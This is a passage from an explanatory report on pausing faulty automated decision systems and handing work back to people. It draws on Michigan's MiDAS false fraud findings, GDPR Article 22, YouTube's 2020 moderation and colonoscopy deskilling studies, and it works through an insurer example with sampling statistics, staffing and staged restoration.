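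MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, either by post or through an online account. People who had chosen the online account received an email that asked them to check it but did not mention fraud. The system went back six years, so some recipients had stopped claiming long before. Anyone who did not reply within 10 or 14 days was found guilty of intentional fraud by default. MiDAS made the same finding if people denied giving false information but ticked "I needed the money" when asked why they had felt entitled to benefits.

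The agency demanded repayment with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days could lose tax refunds and part of their wages. According to the court, many people did not learn of the finding until that deadline had passed.

In August 2015, four months after a group of claimants sued, the agency switched off automatic fraud findings. It reviewed the first large batch of them in 2016. The Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% among the 22,427 cases reviewed by then. People usually quote this figure, but it was an interim result.

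The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
| Computer opened the case, then an investigator took over | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |

Some people whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. The 85% is therefore the share of computer findings that the agency could not support. Those unsupported findings were still a serious failure, because the finding of intent triggered the penalties.

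None of these people had appealed. Appeals settled only 4,955 cases from the same period, by the agency's count. Even if all those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected about one wrong finding in ten.

### What the cases with human involvement show

Investigators were involved in more than a third of the reviewed cases, and the agency still reversed 44% of their fraud findings, partly because investigators often worked from the same faulty information as the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in an interim review of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, 72% of the reversals concerned wages averaged over a quarter. An investigator who saw $500 of averaged wages for a week when someone was on benefits seemed to have proof of a false claim, and only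 a call to the employer would have shown otherwise.

Staff could also apply the same decision rules as MiDAS, and in some cases a person did little more than record that no reply had arrived. One of the contractors had recommended automation partly because staff thought fraud findings were too harsh and were reluctant to make them, but that reluctance was probably a useful safeguard.

The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so they may have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud. The reviewers may also have been less willing to overturn a colleague's decision than a computer's.

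Even the number of automatic decisions is hard to establish. During one lawsuit, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the fraud findings might have been fully automated, but its review classed 64% of the cases as resolved by computer. The two figures presumably use different definitions of a human decision. An operator can avoid this dispute by logging what each person looked at and changed, as well as whose name is on the case.

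People seem to have helped most when they brought in new facts. In the interim review, 15% of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and got information the agency had lacked. The insurer's reviewers would also find some mistakes only by calling customers.

### Refunds and lawsuits

The agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million in August 2017, two to four years after the original findings. Most reversals did not lead to a refund. In the interim review, the agency owed money in only 13% of the reversed cases, and in the rest it had often never collected the penalty. For the people who were owed nothing, reversal ended a debt they might have worried about for years.

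Compensation for other harm took longer. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan (2024). By then, some claimants had waited about ten years.

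The settlement also reached far fewer people than the look-back. About 3,000 people shared in it, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), while MiDAS had wrongly accused about 40,000. One reason was an earlier court decision that, according to the State of Michigan (2022), reduced the number of people eligible.

In a separate federal lawsuit, the judge accepted that many people had legitimate grievances but found that their experiences differed too much for them to seek compensation in a single case. A federal appeals court later ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. The court noted in its judgment, published by FindLaw, that the four remaining claimants had lost money only months or years after the fraud findings, when the state refused them new benefits or took their wages or tax refunds.

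Michigan could have used that delay as a hold period. With 85% of the computer's findings unsupported, a reviewer who reread ten at random would have found eight or nine bad ones on average. A delay protects people only if someone uses it to check the decisions, or if the people affected know they need to object.

### The right to a human decision under GDPR

In the European Union, people can sometimes demand that a person reconsider an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, a contract with them makes the decision necessary,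 or EU or national law authorises it.

An operator that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. According to PANELFIT's data protection guide, *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new from the person concerned. An employee who can only repeat the computer's reasons to a customer would not meet this standard.

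If the insurer operated in the EU and relied on the contract exception, each of its 360 wrongly refused customers could probably ask for a person to decide the claim. But Article 22 gives this right to individuals, so it does not itself require the insurer to look for affected customers who don't ask. If customers asked as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients appeal, about 319 of the 360 would get no review.

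The word "solely" also limits Article 22, which does not apply if an employee genuinely considers each case before deciding it, even if the employee relies on bad data. GDPR does not cover Michigan's agency, but the cases handled by the agency's investigators show how many mistakes can remain after a human decision. The limit is reasonable because a person who has already had a human decision may gain little from a right to another one. But it gives operators an incentive to add a quick human approval and claim that the decision is no longer automated. Whether that approval counts should depend on what the employee examined and whether they could realistically have disagreed.

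The EU may also change the rule. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that a European Commission proposal would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft from the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force.

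## Returning part of the work to manual handling

When an operator pauses a faulty AI system, people may have to decide new cases until engineers repair it. It usually makes sense to hand over only the segment with the fault. If the insurer gave all 14,400 daily claims to people at six minutes each, it would need about 206 claims handlers on duty, compared with 34 for storm damage claims alone. The AI system may also be working well on the other claims, and hurried staff could easily do worse.

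IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that in 2026 Alex Murray, head of the new centre Police.AI, intervened to stop some forces in England and Wales from introducing AI tools for court statements. An invented detail in a statement could contaminate evidence. Murray still saw potential in using AI to analyse CCTV footage and sort large volumes of digital evidence.

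Withdrawing the system from one segment may leave the same fault in others. A change that spoiled storm-damage decisions might also have affected burst-pipe claims, so the insurer should also sample decisions from a few neighbouring segments.

### Choosing a segment and testing it

Alerts and complaints can suggest where errors cluster, but counting them is misleading. Motor claims may produce the most confirmed errors only because the insurer receives so many of them. Error rates based only on alerts are also unreliable, because the judge may detect mistakes more reliably in some claim types than in others. The insurer therefore needs a random sample of all the segment's decisions, flagged or not. Reviewers should decide each sampled claim again without seeing the AI system's answer.

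Suppose they do this for 200 storm-damage claims, which takes 20 hours, and find 12 wrong decisions, an error rate of 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the segment's true error rate runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The insurer had agreed in advance that people would take over any segment with an error rate above 3%. The whole interval is above that limit, so storm-damage claims go back to manual handling.

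Managers should set the limit before they know which work it will disrupt, as with OpenAI's commitment to pause. The limit should depend on how well people would do the work and how much a mistake costs. If handlers get 1% of claims wrong and deciding a claim by hand costs an extra $10, replacing a system that gets 3% wrong prevents one mistake for every $500 spent. Correcting a wrong refusal costs the insurer $200, so the 3% limit is worthwhile only if the insurer also counts about $300 of harm to the customer. An insurer that counted only its own costs would set the limit at 6%, and the error rate in this sample would not clearly exceed that. If the handlers themselves got 6% wrong, giving them the work would achieve nothing, so the insurer should test their decisions in the same way.

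Results near the limit are harder to act on. Nine errors in 200 claims would give an interval from 2.4% to 8.3%, which includes the 3% limit. At the same error rate, reviewers would have to read about 600 claims before the whole interval was above the limit. The insurer can keep storm damage claims paused while they read, because a pause of a day or two requires less evidence than weeks of manual handling.

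The rule will also miss some bad segments. It takes at least 11 errors in 200 claims to put the whole interval above 3%, and a segment with a true error rate of 6% would produce fewer than 11 about a third of the time.

### Searching until something looks bad

An insurer that checks many small segments of its claims is likely to find one that looks bad by chance. For example, if it divides claims by type, region and language into 60 segments and samples 50 decisions from each, and the AI system's true error rate is 2% in every segment, the chance that at least one sample contains four or more errors (8% or higher) is about two in three. A manager who picks out the segment with the worst result is therefore probably reacting to chance.

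The insurer can guard against this by using the first samples only to choose which segment to investigate, then testing that segment on new claims. If the segment's true error rate is 2%, a new sample of 200 will contain 11 or more errors only about once in 400 attempts. The reviewers must leave the original 50 claims out of the new sample, because the segment was chosen for the high number of errors in those claims.

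Testing the same segment repeatedly causes a similar problem. If one test in 400 gives a false result, an insurer that tested a healthy segment every week would have about a 12% chance of withdrawing the AI system needlessly during the year. Routine weekly checks therefore need a stricter rule, or a second sample before anyone acts.

Very small segments may not be worth testing. A segment with five claims a day would take 40 days to supply 200 claims. A handler could decide all five in half an hour a day, which is less work than proving that the AI system can't decide them correctly.

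### Switching the routing

Once the insurer has confirmed the fault, it changes the rule that sends each new claim to the AI system or to a person. If the AI system itself sorts the claims, a storm-damage claim that it mislabels "burst pipe" would stay with the system instead of going to a person. It is safer to route claims by something the customer supplied, such as the cause of damage ticked on the form, and to send unclear ones to a person.

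Someone also has to stop any refusal letters that the system has drafted but not sent. The look-back covers claims the system has already decided. Before relying on the new routing, staff can submit a few invented storm-damage claims and check that each one reaches a handler.

### Thirty-four handlers, or a growing backlog

The segment receives 2,400 claims a day. At six minutes each, they take 240 hours to handle, which is a day's work for about 34 handlers with seven productive hours apiece. To have that many on duty seven days a week, the insurer would have to employ about 53.

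With only ten handlers available, the insurer can decide 700 claims a day, and the other 1,700 join a backlog. After a week the backlog is 11,900. A customer who files a claim then will wait 17 days if the handlers take claims in order. Even if the repaired AI system takes over all new claims after that week, the ten handlers will need 17 days to clear the backlog.

The most effective remedy is usually to narrow the segment returned to people. If all 12 errors in the sample were wrong refusals, the AI system could keep approving claims while people decided the ones it wanted to refuse. It refuses about 26% of storm-damage claims, or 624 a day. Deciding these would take 62 of the 70 hours that ten handlers have each day, so a busy day would still create a queue. The remedy also depends on a correct diagnosis, and 12 errors are limited evidence. If one error in ten were a wrong approval, there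 would still be a 28% chance of seeing none among the 12.

The insurer could instead delay less urgent cases, so that handlers help a family with a hole in the roof before one with a broken fence. This reduces the harm but not the backlog, since 1,700 claims a day are still left waiting. If urgent claims fill the handlers' day, they never get to the fence claim. A maximum waiting time would prevent that at first, but within weeks most of the backlog would have exceeded the limit, and the handlers would again be taking claims in the order they arrived.

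Some operators can limit new work, as Waymo did when it paused its taxis during the San Francisco power cut. This works well for a service people can do without for a day, but the insurer's customers have already paid for their cover and cannot choose when a storm arrives. If the insurer made claims harder to submit, the same people would still be waiting, but they would no longer appear in its figures.

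The AI system can also draft decisions for people to approve or change. If this cuts handling time from six minutes to two, ten handlers can decide 2,100 claims a day and the backlog grows by only 300. But a handler with two minutes may accept a wrong draft, as many of the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions about breast scans. If the handlers caught half the system's mistakes, the error rate would fall from 6% to 3%, which only just meets the limit. A draft that set out the facts and the relevant policy wording without recommending a decision would probably influence them less but also save less time.

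For this fault, having people decide the claims that the AI system would refuse looks like the best choice, as long as someone rechecks a sample of the approvals every day in case the diagnosis is wrong. Handlers will still know that the system marked every claim they see for refusal, so a second person should reread some of the refusals they uphold.

### YouTube's removals in 2020

YouTube had far fewer reviewers after it sent many of its moderators home at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how software normally finds suspect videos and people then assess them. Each quarter, reviewers clear millions of the videos that the software flags. With fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove only the videos they had time to check or let the software remove more videos without human review. It chose the second option,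 knowing that the software would remove some harmless videos.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020) and the appeal figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. YouTube says removals more than doubled, but these totals give an increase of 87%.

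People appealed slightly under 3% of removals in both quarters, so appeals rose mostly because removals rose. The higher success rate of appeals is better evidence that the decisions had become less accurate. As with the Medicare Advantage appeals, though, that rate can't be applied to the removals that nobody appealed.

The figures also can't show how the software compares with human reviewers, because YouTube changed its standards at the same time. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to miss fewer harmful videos, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Human reviewers following the same instructions would also have removed more harmless videos.

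YouTube reduced the harm from the software's mistakes in a way that other operators could copy. When a video was removed without human review, YouTube did not issue a strike (a penalty against the channel) unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also assigned more staff to appeals. Similarly, when no handler is free to check a claim, the insurer could have its AI system tell the customer that the claim needs more time instead of refusing it.

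In August YouTube announced that returning reviewers would go to the "highest impact areas". By September it was bringing back more of them, its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times. YouTube was returning work to people by segment, and it chose the segments by how much harm a mistake could do. Error rates matter too, because reviewers add little where the software is nearly always right, even if the stakes are high.

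### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

YouTube lost its reviewers because of a pandemic, but operators can also choose to give up manual capacity. In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line. The bot identifies what callers want and passes them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank announced that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them linked to the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

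The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff disagreed. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts. It told the magazine Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it had apologised to the employees. They could stay in their jobs, move within the bank or still take redundancy. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cites the Australian Financial Review, adds that the bank had to concede calls had risen.

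Both claims about the calls could be true. The bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week while other calls increased by more than that, but staffing has to match the total. The reduction the bank claimed was also small compared with the job cuts. At 32 productive hours a week each, 45 people work 1,440 hours, so the 2,000 avoided calls would have had to average about 43 minutes to account for all 45 jobs. The bank may also have expected the bot to shorten other calls or to improve over time.

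The bank restored the jobs but did not necessarily withdraw the bot. The timing matters to an operator planning a manual fallback, because if the bank had dismissed the 45 people before discovering that calls were rising, it would have had to recruit and train replacements while customers waited.

No automated monitor prompted the change at YouTube or Commonwealth Bank, and the reported cases from 2026 are similar. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* reports that Starbucks removed an AI stock-checking tool from all its locations after workers complained that it confused oat milk with whole milk. Police.AI acted on concerns about accuracy.

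There appears to be no well-documented case from 2026 in which an operator returned a segment of work to people because of a monitor's findings rather than complaints or outside pressure. Such cases may exist, since a company that catches a fault early has little reason to publicise it. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's auto mode, which works on a much smaller scale, returning a single coding session to manual approval after repeated blocks. The case for choosing segments by sampling therefore rests more on statistics than on evidence of operators doing it.

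### Why manual capacity fades

A plan to return work to people assumes that they can still do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this becomes less true the longer a machine does the work. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong.

Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Yet taking over manually demands more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the process. The person also starts without a sense of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of this.

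She also warned that, although the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, their successors would never have done so. Classroom teaching would not be enough, because people understand and remember little of what they have not practised.

At the insurer, the handlers who decided storm-damage claims before the AI system arrived will gradually leave. If 15% leave each year and the insurer does not replace them, 34 handlers become 21 after three years. If those 21 are out of practice and need nine minutes per claim instead of six, they can decide 980 claims a day, about 40% of the claims that arrive.

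Their logins also expire, their letter templates go out of date, and the insurer may have written its latest policy changes only into the AI system's instructions. The insurer would discover these problems only on the day it switched the routing, because they don't show while the AI system is working.

### What colonoscopy studies show about lost skill

The most prominent evidence that AI can weaken unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software and counted how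 many found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days without the software, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

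However, the study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment did not capture. In comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause.

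Another result makes the decline harder to interpret. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still less than the 28.4% they found before they had the software. Either their own attention had declined more than the software could make up for, or something about the patients or the workload had lowered detection both with and without it. The study cannot separate these explanations.

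Three months also seems too short for doctors who averaged nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and became less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the effect might fade once the software was gone.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to that idea. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after stopping. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the software, but their results afterwards were not significantly different from before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that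 the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their decline may have been temporary.

The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a slight improvement. The trial also counted polyps by the size the doctors judged them to be, instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory.

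The doctors in both countries performed colonoscopies throughout, so neither study shows what happens to people who stop doing a job altogether. A claims handler who has not decided a storm-damage claim for two years is closer to Bainbridge's plant operator and may well have lost more skill. Direct evidence about AI is scarce even in medicine, where a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found such evidence only in the Polish study.

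### Keeping people ready

Bainbridge's preferred remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. The insurer could do the same by permanently sending a random 5% of storm-damage claims to people. That is 120 claims a day, which would cost about $440,000 a year at an extra $10 each. Each of the 34 people would handle three or four claims a day. Nobody knows whether that is enough to preserve the skill, but it would keep the logins and templates in use. It would also give the insurer a current error rate for its handlers, which it needs to set a sensible limit for the AI system.

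Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on work was impractical, but warned that they cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. The insurer's equivalent is a drill in which people take over all storm-damage claims for a day. A drill covering 2,400 claims costs about $24,000. It would quickly show whether 34 people can be at their desks, which a calculation on paper cannot. But staff who perform well for a day may not keep up that pace for three weeks.

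The most expensive remedy is to keep enough handlers on staff. If the insurer has ten on duty and wants another 24 in reserve, the reserve costs $8,400 a day at $50 an hour per person, or about $3.1 million a year. That is roughly a third of what the AI system saves on storm damage. The insurer can recover much of this cost by giving the reserve handlers other work, such as reviewing alerts, as long as that work can wait. But a serious fault also produces more alerts and requires a look-back, so the same people could be needed to handle claims, review alerts and do the look-back at the same time.

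Hiring temporary staff from an outside firm would be cheaper, but after a large storm every insurer would turn to the same firms in the same week. A reasonable compromise might be to pay for manual handling of the 5% of claims and two drills a year, and to keep enough handlers to decide the refusals, the narrower segment most likely to need manual handling. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Managers are likely to find that spending hardest to justify when nothing has gone wrong for years.

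### Restoring the AI system

The backlog of 11,900 waiting customers creates pressure to restore the AI system before anyone has confirmed that the repair works. The insurer should therefore write its criteria for restoration when it sets its 3% limit, and return work to the system in stages.

| Stage | What the AI system does | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides old claims again, with no effect on customers | Engineers can explain the fault, and the system now gets the known mistakes right |
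| Shadow running | Decides new claims alongside handlers, who do not see its answers | No more than five errors in 400 claims |
| Partial return | Decides 10% of new claims, chosen at random | A further 400 decisions pass the same test, and the judge is flagging test errors |
| Full return | Decides all new claims | Regular samples stay within the limit, with handlers on standby for the first few months |

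The test for restoring the system is stricter than the test for withdrawing it. The insurer withdrew the system because the whole confidence interval for the error rate was above 3%, and restores it only when the whole interval is below 3%. Five errors in 400 meet this test because the upper end of the interval is 2.9%. Two errors in 200 would not be enough, even though the rate is only 1%, because the upper end would be 3.6%. The gap between the two tests also stops the segment from switching back and forth whenever a sample falls slightly to one side of the limit.

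Shadow running adds little work because people are deciding the claims anyway. A second handler only has to decide the claims where the system and the first handler disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree, in case both made the same mistake. Ten handlers could produce 400 comparisons in a day, but the insurer should spread them over at least a week, since one day's claims may all come from the same storm.

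The partial return limits the damage if the repair has failed. At an error rate of 6%, a system that decides 240 claims a day makes about 14 mistakes, compared with 144 if it decided 2,400. For the same reason, the insurer should not give the restored system the whole backlog at once. If the fault were still there, the system would make about 700 more wrong decisions on the 11,900 old claims in an afternoon.

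Each person who signs off the restoration should confirm something they can check. The engineer responsible for the repair confirms that the team has found the cause and not just stopped the symptoms. OpenAI had not found the cause when it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The head of claims confirms the sample results and keeps the handlers available in case the system fails again. Final approval should come from a senior manager whose targets do not depend on the backlog, such as the head of risk, because the person under most pressure to clear 11,900 claims is badly placed to judge whether the system is ready. If that manager refuses, the handlers continue to process storm damage claims. After several failed repairs, the insurer may have to hire enough handlers to do this permanently.
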